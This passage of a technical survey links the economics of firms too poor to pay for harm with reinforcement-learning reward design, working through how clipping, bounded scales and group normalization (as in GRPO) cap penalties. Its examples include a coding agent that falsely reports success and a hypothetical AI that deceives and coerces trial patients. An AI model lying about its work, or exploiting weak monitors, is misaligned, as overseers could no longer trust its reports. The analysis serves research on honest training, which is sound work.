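The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points, from a base of about 10 per cent. The online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* gives estimated exit rates by size of firm, with each year running from March to February:

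| Firms by output | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output fell by about 5 per cent on average among the smallest 80 per cent of firms. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

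Environmental damage fell too. Owners are supposed to plug wells with cement when they stop producing, and wells left for the state to plug are called "orphan" wells. Firms that quit the industry after the change left 65 per cent fewer orphan wells per lease operated, and small firms left 76 per cent fewer. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the improvement came from small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones.

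Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active rigs. This estimate is less reliable than the one for exits, because it compares the whole state before and after the law. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 per cent.

Exits alone would not prove that the firms had been judgment-proof, because the rule may also have driven out some small producers who would have paid for any damage they did. A bond costs money to arrange, and insurers sometimes demand collateral. But the firms that left were more likely to have poor environmental records, and the largest firms, which could already pay, hardly reacted. Both facts fit Shavell's account better than they fit a general rise in costs.

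Bonds did not stop wells from ending up with firms that may be unable to plug them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of well transfers between firms from 1992 to 2023. Wells that earn little are especially likely to change hands, and to go to firms with lower revenues. *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026) reports that recently transferred wells are 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than others. Plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000, so under the Texas rules a $25,000 bond for ten wells might cover only one. A transfer may still have an innocent explanation, since a small firm can sometimes run an old well more cheaply.

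### Parent companies and toxic waste

While the Texas law made firms answer for more of the harm they caused, a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling reduced parent companies' liability for pollution by their subsidiaries. Under the federal Superfund law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of about $43 million for those on its priority list. When a subsidiary could not pay, some regional appeals courts held its parent liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. Others held the parent liable only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only if it had run the polluting facility itself or had abused the corporate form.

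Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents more protection with plants in regions where the narrow test already applied. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that emitted the same chemicals, so a company-wide policy change or a shift in the use of one chemical should not explain the results.

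Over the following five years, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the newly protected plants relative to the others. Investments in cleaner production, such as modified equipment, fell by 15 to 17 per cent, while output and employment did not detectably change. The plants appear to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention, not because they produced more. Akey and Appel found the effect mainly in subsidiaries with weaker finances. This supports the judgment-proof explanation, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

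The effect is modest compared with the changes in Texas, perhaps because other federal rules still governed waste at working plants. *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, from the Strategic Management Society, links each extra layer of corporate hierarchy to a much larger figure, a 39 per cent increase in toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies may add layers because their business was already polluting.

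### AI developers and catastrophic harm

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies the same reasoning to companies that develop advanced AI. If an AI system helped terrorists build a biological weapon, the damages could bankrupt its developer, or the disaster could leave no working courts to award them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of this size.

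If he is right, ordinary damages would give developers very little reason to be careful. For example, a developer with $100 billion in assets might face a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is about $10 billion. Because the developer can pay no more than its assets, its expected liability is $110 million, roughly 1 per cent of that harm. If the catastrophe were impossible, the developer would be liable for all of the expected harm.

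Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He thinks it unlikely that any single AI company could cover damage that large. His claim is more convincing for the pandemic than for the hurricane, because some of the largest AI developers have market values above a trillion dollars. But market value depends heavily on expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out just as the claims arrived. A company that develops AI through a subsidiary may also be able to keep its other assets out of claimants' reach.

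Weil favours strict liability for AI developers. Shavell's model gives a reason to hesitate, since negligence gives stronger incentives to a party that can't pay in full. Suppose the developer with $100 billion faces a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a $150 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $1 billion. Under strict liability, it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $100 million, so the developer would not take it. Under negligence, the developer would take it, because doing so would remove its entire expected liability of $200 million.

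This advantage disappears if courts can't say what due care is. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and that a negligence rule would only push developers to adopt established practices. Strict liability would also reward them for finding new ones. The better rule therefore depends partly on whether the most useful precautions are already known.

Weil proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by penalizing developers for near misses, while they can still pay. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit 100 patients, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient would then receive $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond compensation), so that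 the developer pays for the risk it took.

Under existing American law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could change these rules. He accepts that juries would find it hard to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, but points out that regulators face the same difficulty and have to make their estimate earlier, before the system has failed in a way that reveals its risks.

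The proposal also works badly if near misses are rare, as Weil concedes. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments led to a lawsuit over a near miss, the developer's expected payment would be $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Courts would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, and some developers could not pay that either. In a comment under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the award partly on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one.

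Friedman proposes to make more money available instead. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. This would give them a reason to watch each other and share safety methods. To the objection that a company might take more risks if its competitors had to pay for the consequences, Friedman replies that a judgment-proof company already leaves the excess to its victims, who are less able than its competitors to restrain it. He would normally make the others pay only after the responsible company had paid all it could. His scheme would raise the cap from one company's assets to those of the industry, which might cover another Katrina but perhaps not another pandemic.

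## Fixed limits on penalties: clipping and bounded reward scales

A court cannot choose how much a defendant owns, but designers of reinforcement learning systems usually write the cap on penalties into the reward code, often to keep training stable and without considering its effect on honesty. The cap may be an explicit cut-off or the lowest value on a scoring scale.

### Reward clipping in Atari games

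Reward clipping replaces every reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. DQN (deep Q-network), a well-known 2015 system, learned to play many Atari video games with the same settings. Scores vary widely between games, so its designers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed that clipping rewards can change what an agent learns. Clipping makes no difference in Pong, where no reward falls outside the range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost between 100 and 1,600, but after clipping each counts as 1. The agent therefore learned to collect rewards often, without preferring ghosts to pellets.

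Their alternative, Pop-Art, rescales instead of clipping. The agent learns to predict the total future reward from each action. Pop-Art keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values to be predicted, trains the network on normalized values, and converts its predictions back to the original scale. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer to keep the converted predictions the same. It still limits the normalized values, but much more loosely than clipping does. With the Atari settings, none can be more than 100 standard deviations from the mean.

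With Pop-Art, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games, and the median difference in score was 0.4 per cent. It did worse in some games, such as Time Pilot, where it learned to rush at a mothership worth many points, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run.

### Clipping the total or clipping the penalty

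For the coding agent, an honest report of failure earns 0, an undetected false report earns 1 and a caught one earns 1 − *f*. Suppose the program clips the total reward to the range from −1 to 1. Any penalty of 2 or more then gives a caught lie −1, so the expected reward for lying is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*.

Lying therefore raises the expected reward until *p* exceeds one half, whatever *f* is. If the monitor catches one lie in five, the average reward for lying is 0.6 whether the nominal penalty is 6 or 6,000.

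The result is worse if the program clips the penalty to −1 before adding it to the task reward. A caught lie earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an honest admission. The expected reward for lying is 1 − *p*, so no detection rate below 100 per cent deters it.

The general condition depends on three rewards. Let *u* be the reward for an undetected lie, *h* the reward for honesty and *m* the lowest reward that a caught lie can receive. Lying has a lower expected reward than honesty only if (1 − *p*)*u* + *pm* < *h*, which rearranges to

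*p* > (*u* − *h*)/(*u* − *m*).

This condition has the same form as the one for an offender with limited wealth, *p* > *g*/*W*. Its numerator is the gain from lying, and its denominator is the most a caught liar can lose.

| Reward design, with a very large nominal penalty | Honest failure | Undetected lie | Caught lie | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total clipped to [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
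| Total clipped to [−3, 3] | 0 | 1 | −3 | 25% |
| Penalty clipped to −1, then added | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Total clipped to [0, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A requirement that *p* exceed 100 per cent means that the penalty cannot deter lying at all.

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) describes EvoKernel, a system in which a language model writes low-level code for specialized chips. A filter rejects code that cheats, for example by calling a ready-made library function. In the drafting stage, code that passes every check earns 1 and all other code earns −1, so a caught cheat scores the same as an honest attempt that doesn't compile. On these rewards alone, a model that cannot write working code loses no reward by cheating. However, EvoKernel uses the rewards to estimate which stored examples are worth showing to the model, not to change the model's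 parameters. A cheat that got past the filter would therefore raise the estimated value of the examples that led to it.

### When a clip is harmless

Clipping has no effect if every reward already lies within the allowed range. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to coordinate characters in video games. It adds up rewards for progress and success, subtracts penalties for failures and clips the total to the range from −1 to 1. The positive rewards add up to at most 1, and the largest penalty, for a deadlock in which characters wait for each other indefinitely, is also 1, so the total stays within the range even before clipping.

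The clip would start to affect scores if the designers raised the deadlock penalty. A deadlocked plan can earn at most 0.4 in positive rewards, so once the penalty reached 1.4, every such plan would score −1 and raising the penalty further would have no effect.

The clip does bind in *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to rate scientific papers from 1 to 10 according to how often other researchers will cite them. The reward is 10 minus 1.8 times the error, plus a bonus of 4 for a high rating of an exceptionally cited paper, clipped to the range from 1 to 14. The upper limit never binds, because the highest possible reward before clipping is 14. The lower limit binds once the error reaches 5 points, unless the bonus applies. If a paper deserves a 10, ratings of 5 and 1 therefore earn the same reward, and training gives the model no reason to prefer the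 5.

Clipping can reduce a penalty and still leave it large enough to deter lying. Suppose an honest answer earns 0, an uncaught lie earns 1, and lies are caught with probability *p* = 0.2. A caught lie must then earn less than −4 for lying to have a lower expected reward than honesty. If rewards are clipped to the range −5 to 5, a nominal penalty of 30 becomes an effective penalty of 6, but the expected reward for lying is still negative, at −0.2.

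A designer who has to keep rewards between −1 and 1 can also divide all of them by the same positive number. This divides every expected reward by that number too, so the ranking of the answers stays the same. Clipping changes only the rewards outside the range and can reverse the ranking. The table shows both methods for a penalty of 6 and *p* = 0.2.

| Treatment | Honest failure | Undetected lie | Caught lie | Expected reward for lying |
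|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Divide every reward by 5 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Clip to [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |

Dividing the rewards weakens them relative to the KL term, which keeps the model near its starting point. If the agent initially lies half the time and *β* is 0.05, training reduces the lying rate to 31 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under the original rewards. Dividing *β* by 5 as well restores the original result. In standard GRPO, though, dividing all the rewards by the same number doesn't change the advantage, because the standard deviation is divided by that number too.

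### Squashed reward-model scores

Reward models can produce scores of any size. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend bounding them with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), where *x* is the answer's score minus the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result is always between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 when the two answers score the same, and changes less and less as the difference grows in either direction.

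If a designer subtracts an honesty penalty before this step, the curve flattens the penalty as well. Suppose the honest admission is the reference answer, so it earns 0.5 after squashing. An undetected lie scores 1 point more and earns 0.73. The reward for a caught lie depends on the penalty:

| Nominal penalty | Caught lie, before squashing | Caught lie, after squashing | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
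| 3 | −2 | 0.12 | 38% |
| 6 | −5 | 0.007 | 32% |
| 600 | −599 | about 0 | 32% |

Raising the penalty from 6 to 600 barely lowers the detection rate needed to deter lying. That rate is still below the 50 per cent needed with a clip at −1 and 1, because the sigmoid also shrinks the gain from an undetected lie from 1 to 0.23. If the designer subtracts the penalty after applying the sigmoid, the total can fall below zero and the sigmoid no longer caps the penalty. A penalty of about 1.2 would then be enough at *p* = 0.2.

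Some methods limit only high rewards, so they would not cap a penalty for dishonesty. Fu and colleagues tested a ceiling that replaced any score above 5 with 5 and left lower scores unchanged. Another method they compared uses the logarithm of the sigmoid of the score, which levels off for good answers, but for very bad answers it falls almost as fast as the score. A third method clips scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean. This caps penalties too, but the cap moves during training.

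### Graders with a fixed scale

For tasks with no simple test of success, developers often use a rubric, a checklist that a judge model applies to each answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) studies two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. One combines the judge's verdicts on the separate criteria, and the other has the judge read the whole list and return one score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for combining verdicts. The program adds the weights of the criteria that apply, using negative weights for behaviour to avoid, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. It then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so a caught lie cannot score lower than an honest report of failure that earns no points.

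An answer that earns points can lose some for a lie, but it can make up the loss by earning more elsewhere. Suppose a rubric has 20 positive points and deducts 5 for a false claim. An honest answer that earns 10 points scores 0.5. A dishonest answer that earns 15 points, perhaps by adding advice that nobody asked for, gets the same score after the deduction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this kind of compensation in medical answers, though the fault there was poor judgement about the patient's case, not lying. Training a small model on such rewards raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

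A veto prevents a model from offsetting a violation with credit earned elsewhere. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed violation cancels all credit for the answer and the rest of the rubric, so the model loses everything the answer would have earned. This is the largest penalty possible on a scale that starts at zero, but a caught lie still scores no lower than an honest answer that earns nothing.

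Penalties for several faults can also add up to more than the limit. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, train a model with 124 billion parameters to write small web applications. A judge lists the faults in each application, and the program adds up a penalty for each one, such as 0.35 for a missing core feature, and caps the total just below 1. Three missing core features add up to 1.05, so a fourth doesn't increase the penalty, and Stigler's objection to uniformly severe punishment applies here too. The cap ensures that an application that runs always scores above 0.2, while one that fails to run scores at most 0.1.

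In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) clip each criterion's score before adding the scores, so that one extreme score can't decide the total. This ranked answers more accurately than the methods they compared it with. But they define the correct ranking by how many criteria an answer meets, with every criterion counting equally. If honesty were one of ten such criteria, even a lie detected with certainty could lower an answer's total by at most a tenth of the possible range, and two minor criteria could outweigh it.

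Some graders treat a negative score as an error. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a judge gives each rubric item a score up to some maximum. The program discards any item with a negative score, then divides the sum of the remaining scores by the sum of their maxima. If an answer gets 8 out of 10 for style and 0 out of 10 for honesty, its reward is 8/20, or 0.4. If the judge gives −5 for honesty instead, the program drops that item and the reward rises to 8/10, or 0.8. The rule is a sensible way to handle malformed output, but a designer who added negative scores for dishonesty without changing it would raise the reward for dishonest answers.

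### Long tasks and ending the episode

Language models often receive a single reward for a finished answer. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) covers this case, in which every intermediate reward is zero. An agent working on a long task may instead receive rewards along the way. Training programs commonly discount later rewards, so a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor *γ* is less than 1.

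If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible discounted total is

*S* = 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + *γ*³ + …

Multiplying *S* by *γ* gives the same series without its first term, which is 1. Therefore *S* − *γS* = 1, and *S* = 1/(1 − *γ*). For *γ* = 0.99, the total must lie between −100 and 100.

A single clipped penalty is worth at most 1, but the gain from a lie may build up over many steps. Suppose a false progress report lets an agent collect an extra 0.1 at every later step of a very long task. With *γ* = 0.99, those gains are worth 9.9, so one clipped penalty could not offset them even if the monitor caught every lie. If the monitor discovers the lie 300 steps later, discounting also reduces the penalty to about 5 per cent of its size. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that with this discount factor their Atari agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds, which may explain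 the poor result in Time Pilot.

An agent can lose more reward when a monitor ends the episode than it would from any single clipped penalty. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard formulation, in which an agent receives no rewards after an episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that would have earned 0.5 per step indefinitely loses rewards worth 49.5 if the monitor ends the episode. With only 20 steps left, it loses about 9. Ending the episode does not penalize a lie in the final report, because there are no later rewards to lose.

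Termination also works as a penalty only if future rewards are positive. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), on training a robot for work on the Moon, therefore requires every reward term to be non-negative. If an agent instead loses 0.1 at each step to encourage speed, it would gain from being caught in a lie, because stopping a very long task early saves it up to 9.9.

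### PPO's ratio clipping

PPO and GRPO also clip a quantity that has nothing to do with the size of the reward. After the model has produced a batch of answers, the program compares the current probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability when the model produced it. If *ρ* is the ratio of the new probability to the old one and *A* is the advantage, the objective for that token is

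min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*),

where *ε* is often about 0.2. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on simulated movement tasks and recommended starting at 0.25.

A caught lie normally has a negative advantage, so training lowers the probability of its tokens. Once *ρ* falls below 0.8, the second term is smaller and no longer changes with *ρ*, so lowering the probability further would not improve the objective. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, call these flat parts of the objective "zero-gradient regions". If the probability has risen instead, the first term is smaller and training continues to lower the probability.

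Ratio clipping limits how much the program can learn from one batch. The next batch starts again at a ratio of 1, so if each batch cut a token's probability by 20 per cent, ten batches would cut it by 89 per cent. Ratio clipping can therefore leave some lying in place if training stops early, but it does not give lying a higher reward than honesty. Reward clipping can do that, and if it has raised the expected reward for lying to 0.6, further training makes the agent lie more. Even within a single update, ratio clipping sets no hard bound on how far the model's parameters move, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out.

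Muesli, the method that Hessel and colleagues propose, estimates the average outcome of each action before clipping advantages. For the coding agent, that average already includes the chance of detection. With *p* = 0.2 and a penalty of 600, lying is worth −119 on average, and clipping this to −1 still leaves it below the 0 for honesty. Clipping the reward for each caught lie can reverse the order of two actions, but clipping their averages can at most make them tie.

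The web-application training by Jin and colleagues uses both kinds of clipping. Ratio clipping has almost no effect because the training uses each batch for only one update, and the ratio is still essentially 1 when it calculates that update. But the cut-off on summed penalties affects every application with enough faults to reach it.

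## How normalizing rewards within a group limits a penalty

Standard GRPO caps penalties even when the reward code sets no limit through clipping or a scoring scale, because it divides each answer's deviation from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A penalty lowers one answer's reward but also increases that standard deviation.

### The largest possible advantage

Suppose every answer in a group of *G* earns the same reward except one, which earns *D* less because of a penalty. The group mean is then *D*/*G* below the common reward. The penalized answer lies *D*(*G* − 1)/*G* below the mean, and each of the others lies *D*/*G* above it. The average squared deviation is

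[*D*²(*G* − 1)²/*G*² + (*G* − 1)*D*²/*G*²]/*G* = *D*²(*G* − 1)/*G*²,

so the standard deviation is *D*√(*G* − 1)/*G*. Dividing each deviation by it cancels *D*. The penalized answer has an advantage of −√(*G* − 1), and each of the others has an advantage of 1/√(*G* − 1).

| Answers in the group | Advantage of the penalized answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
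| 8 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 16 | −3.87 | 0.26 |
| 32 | −5.57 | 0.18 |

If one answer in a group of *G* is penalized and all the answers would otherwise score the same, a penalty of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 1,000. If the other answers' scores differ, the size of the penalty affects the penalized answer's advantage, which approaches −√(*G* − 1) as the penalty grows.

No pattern of rewards can push an answer's advantage beyond that value. The normalized advantages in a group add up to zero, and their squares add up to *G*. If one answer has an advantage of −*a*, the advantages of the others add up to *a*, and their squares add up to at least *a*²/(*G* − 1), with the minimum when they are all equal. So *a*² + *a*²/(*G* − 1) cannot exceed *G*, which means *a* cannot exceed √(*G* − 1).

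Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by *G* − 1 instead of *G*. *TAP* notes that this multiplies every advantage by √((*G* − 1)/*G*). With eight answers, the limit is −2.47 instead of −2.65.

### Several violations in one group

If *k* answers in a group receive the same penalty, a very large penalty makes the differences among the other answers negligible. The group then looks like *k* answers at −1 and the rest at 0, with a mean of −*k*/*G* and a standard deviation of √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. *TAP* proves that the advantage of each violation approaches −√((*G* − *k*)/*k*), and that of each other answer approaches √(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). In a group of eight, the limits are:

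| Violations | Advantage of each violation | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| 7 | −0.38 | 2.65 |

When most answers break the rule, training discourages each violation only weakly but strongly reinforces the few answers that comply.

The relative sizes of penalties still matter within a group. Suppose six of eight answers score 0, one loses 100 points for a minor lie and another loses 200 for a serious one. Their advantages are −0.90 and −2.33. But if the two lies are in separate groups of eight where every other answer scores 0, both have an advantage of −2.65, so Stigler's objection to uniformly severe punishment applies.

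A large penalty also shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. In the coding agent's earlier group of four reports, with a penalty of 3 points, a true report of success had an advantage of 0.82 and an honest admission of failure had an advantage of 0. With a penalty of 30, the advantages are 0.60 and 0.53, so the update reinforces finishing the task only slightly more than admitting failure. *TAP* proves that the order of such answers never changes, but the gap between them shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the penalty.

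### Rare lies that usually escape detection

The program also divides the small rewards for undetected lies by the group's standard deviation, which can make an undetected lie count as much as a caught one. The cap on advantages would matter less if those rewards stayed small.

Suppose the coding agent faces tasks it cannot finish. It earns 0 for admitting failure and 1 for falsely reporting success. If the monitor catches the lie, it subtracts a penalty of 10, which leaves the agent with −9. The monitor catches one lie in five, so the expected penalty is 2 points, twice the gain from lying, which should be more than enough to meet the deterrence condition.

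If the agent lies in 1 per cent of its reports, about one in 13 groups of eight contains a lie, and over 96 per cent of those groups contain exactly one. In these cases, the lie is the only answer whose reward differs from 0.

| | Undetected lie | Caught lie | Average, with one lie in five caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | −9 | −1 |
| Mean-centred advantage | 0.875 | −7.875 | −0.875 |
| Normalized advantage | 2.65 | −2.65 | 1.59 |

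With the mean-centred advantage, the average update is proportional to 1 − *pf*, which is −1, so lying becomes rarer. Adding the division makes lying more common, even though lying lowers the reward by one point on average.

For any detection probability *p*, the average normalized advantage of a lone lie is

(1 − *p*)√(*G* − 1) − *p*√(*G* − 1) = (1 − 2*p*)√(*G* − 1).

This is negative only if the monitor catches more than half of the lies. The effective penalty is 2 points, since the update is the same as if a caught lie earned 1 − 2 = −1. Clipping the total reward to the range from −1 to 1 imposes the same limit. At *p* = 0.2, the penalty must exceed 5 points to deter the agent.

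A larger group doesn't relax this limit while lies are rare. Sampling 32 answers instead of eight moves a lone caught lie's advantage from −2.65 to −5.57, but it also moves a lone undetected lie's from 2.65 to 5.57. How far the penalty exceeds the gain doesn't matter either. In a group of eight, a penalty of 1.01 leaves a caught lie with a reward of −0.01, just below the honest answers, and dividing by the group's standard deviation still turns that into an advantage of −2.65.

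*TAP* describes the same problem for agents that take shortcuts. Its tasks contain a hidden hazard about a tenth of the time, so acting without checking usually succeeds. When nothing goes wrong in a group, the penalty does not affect the update, and training favours the shortcut. Even when the penalty was raised fourfold or eightfold in training, most hazardous episodes still ended in harm.

### What happens as lying spreads

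As lies become more common, groups start to contain several, some caught and some not. The program divides all the rewards in a group by the same number, so a caught lie with a reward of −9 again counts for more than an undetected lie with a reward of 1. This discourages lying, but perhaps not enough in a small group.

Bottman and Oblomkov prove that, to first order, the sum of the advantages of all the lies in a group determines whether the update makes the model more or less likely to lie in response to the same prompt. The next table shows this sum averaged over every combination of caught and undetected lies, for a group of eight and *p* = 0.2.

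| Lies in the group | Normalized, penalty of 10 | Normalized, penalty growing without limit | Mean-centred, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.35 | −1.50 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.95 | −1.88 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.58 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | −1.88 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.17 | −1.50 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.13 | −0.88 |

Every value in both normalized columns is positive. With this monitor and groups of eight, training therefore pushes the agent towards lying no matter how often it already lies, and even an unlimited penalty would not reverse this.

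Larger groups deter lying better, because a caught lie more often appears alongside undetected ones. With a penalty of 10 and groups of 16, training increases lying when the agent lies in fewer than just over half of its reports and reduces it above that rate, so the agent settles there. With groups of 64, it settles at roughly a tenth. With the mean-centred advantage, lying would decline towards zero for every group size.

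These calculations leave out the KL term and assume that training can change the agent's behaviour on these tasks without affecting it elsewhere. They show the direction of the reward's effect, but in a real model other tasks could strengthen or weaken it.

### Every penalty becomes a penalty of one

Che and colleagues showed that the same thing happens under the scheme that subtracts *λ* for a wrong answer. In that scheme, Chow's rule sets the threshold for *q*, the chance of being right, at *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

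If a model nearly always abstains, a group rarely contains more than one answer. That answer has an advantage of √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, for an average of

*q*√(*G* − 1) − (1 − *q*)√(*G* − 1) = (2*q* − 1)√(*G* − 1).

The penalty *λ* no longer appears, and the average is positive when *q* exceeds one half, which is Chow's threshold for *λ* = 1. Che and colleagues therefore say that the division replaces every designed penalty with an "effective penalty of one". The coding agent's effective penalty of 2 is the same limit, because it includes the 1 point for success that a caught lie also loses.

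At *λ* = 4.5, for example, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right loses 1.2 points on average by answering. But if the model rarely answers, training makes it answer more often. Che and colleagues describe this as "manufacturing the hallucinations" that the penalty was meant to prevent.

They find three regimes, depending on the method and on how often the model answers a question. They call that rate *p*, but the table uses *a* to avoid confusion with the *p* used for detection. The expected reward for answering is *m* = *q* − *λ*(1 − *q*), and the average squared reward is *M* = *q* + *λ*²(1 − *q*).

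| Method | Answer rate | Average push towards answering | The push favours answering if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | Any | Proportional to *am* | *q* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*) |
| Divided by the standard deviation | Small, but well above 1/*G* | About *m*√(*a*/*M*) | *q* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*) |
| Divided by the standard deviation | Far below 1/*G* | About *a*(2*q* − 1)√(*G* − 1) | *q* > 1/2 |

In the middle regime the threshold is correct, but the size of the penalty has little effect on the strength of the push. As *λ* grows, *m* and √*M* both grow in proportion to it, so their ratio levels off. Che and colleagues calculated the push for a question that the model would get right 30 per cent of the time, in groups of 256 with an answer rate of 5 per cent. Raising *λ* from 9 to 200 strengthened the push by about 6 per cent. With the mean-centred advantage, the same change would make the push 23 times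 as strong.

If *q* lies between one half and Chow's threshold, the division encourages rare answers and discourages common ones. The model then tends towards an answer rate that is roughly a multiple of 1/*G*, where *G* is the group size. This multiple grows with *q* and can be large. The coding agent's lies succeed 80 per cent of the time and correspond to answers with *λ* = 9 and a threshold of 90 per cent. When groups are large, the agent settles at about seven lies per group, which explains why, in groups of eight, its lying rate does not settle anywhere below 100 per cent.

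Che and colleagues first checked these formulas by calculating the average over every possible group, then tested them on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, using trivia questions whose answers they had already graded. They froze the model and trained only a four-parameter layer that decided whether to answer. They varied the answer rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9 and group sizes of 64 and 256.

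When answers were rare, the push was the same for every penalty, within the preset tolerance. The formulas also predict that the change between the two normalized regimes occurs at a rate near 1/*G*. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 shifted this rate by a factor of 3.79, close to the expected 4.

This is good evidence that the formulas describe the update correctly, but weaker evidence about how a whole language model would behave after training. Che and colleagues also trained full models to study a collapse into constant abstention, but they did not divide by the standard deviation in those runs, so the runs cannot test the shifted threshold.

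### Small penalties grow to full size

Normalized advantages don't depend on the scale of a group's rewards, so normalizing enlarges small differences in reward as well as shrinking large ones.

Suppose all eight reports in a group honestly admit failure, but one is slightly too long and loses 0.01 points. That report's advantage is −2.65, the same as a lone caught lie would get with a penalty of 10. With the mean-centred advantage, the long report would get −0.00875 and the lie −7.875. When everything else in a group is equal, the length penalty therefore determines the whole update, even if the designer gave length a weight of 0.01 so that it would only break ties.

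Small penalties can therefore interfere with honesty training. For example, admissions of failure may tend to be longer than false reports of success. If the monitor then misses a lie in a group where the two otherwise score the same, a small length penalty pushes the agent towards the lie as strongly as a large one would. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes a noticeable difference only when the rewards are almost identical.

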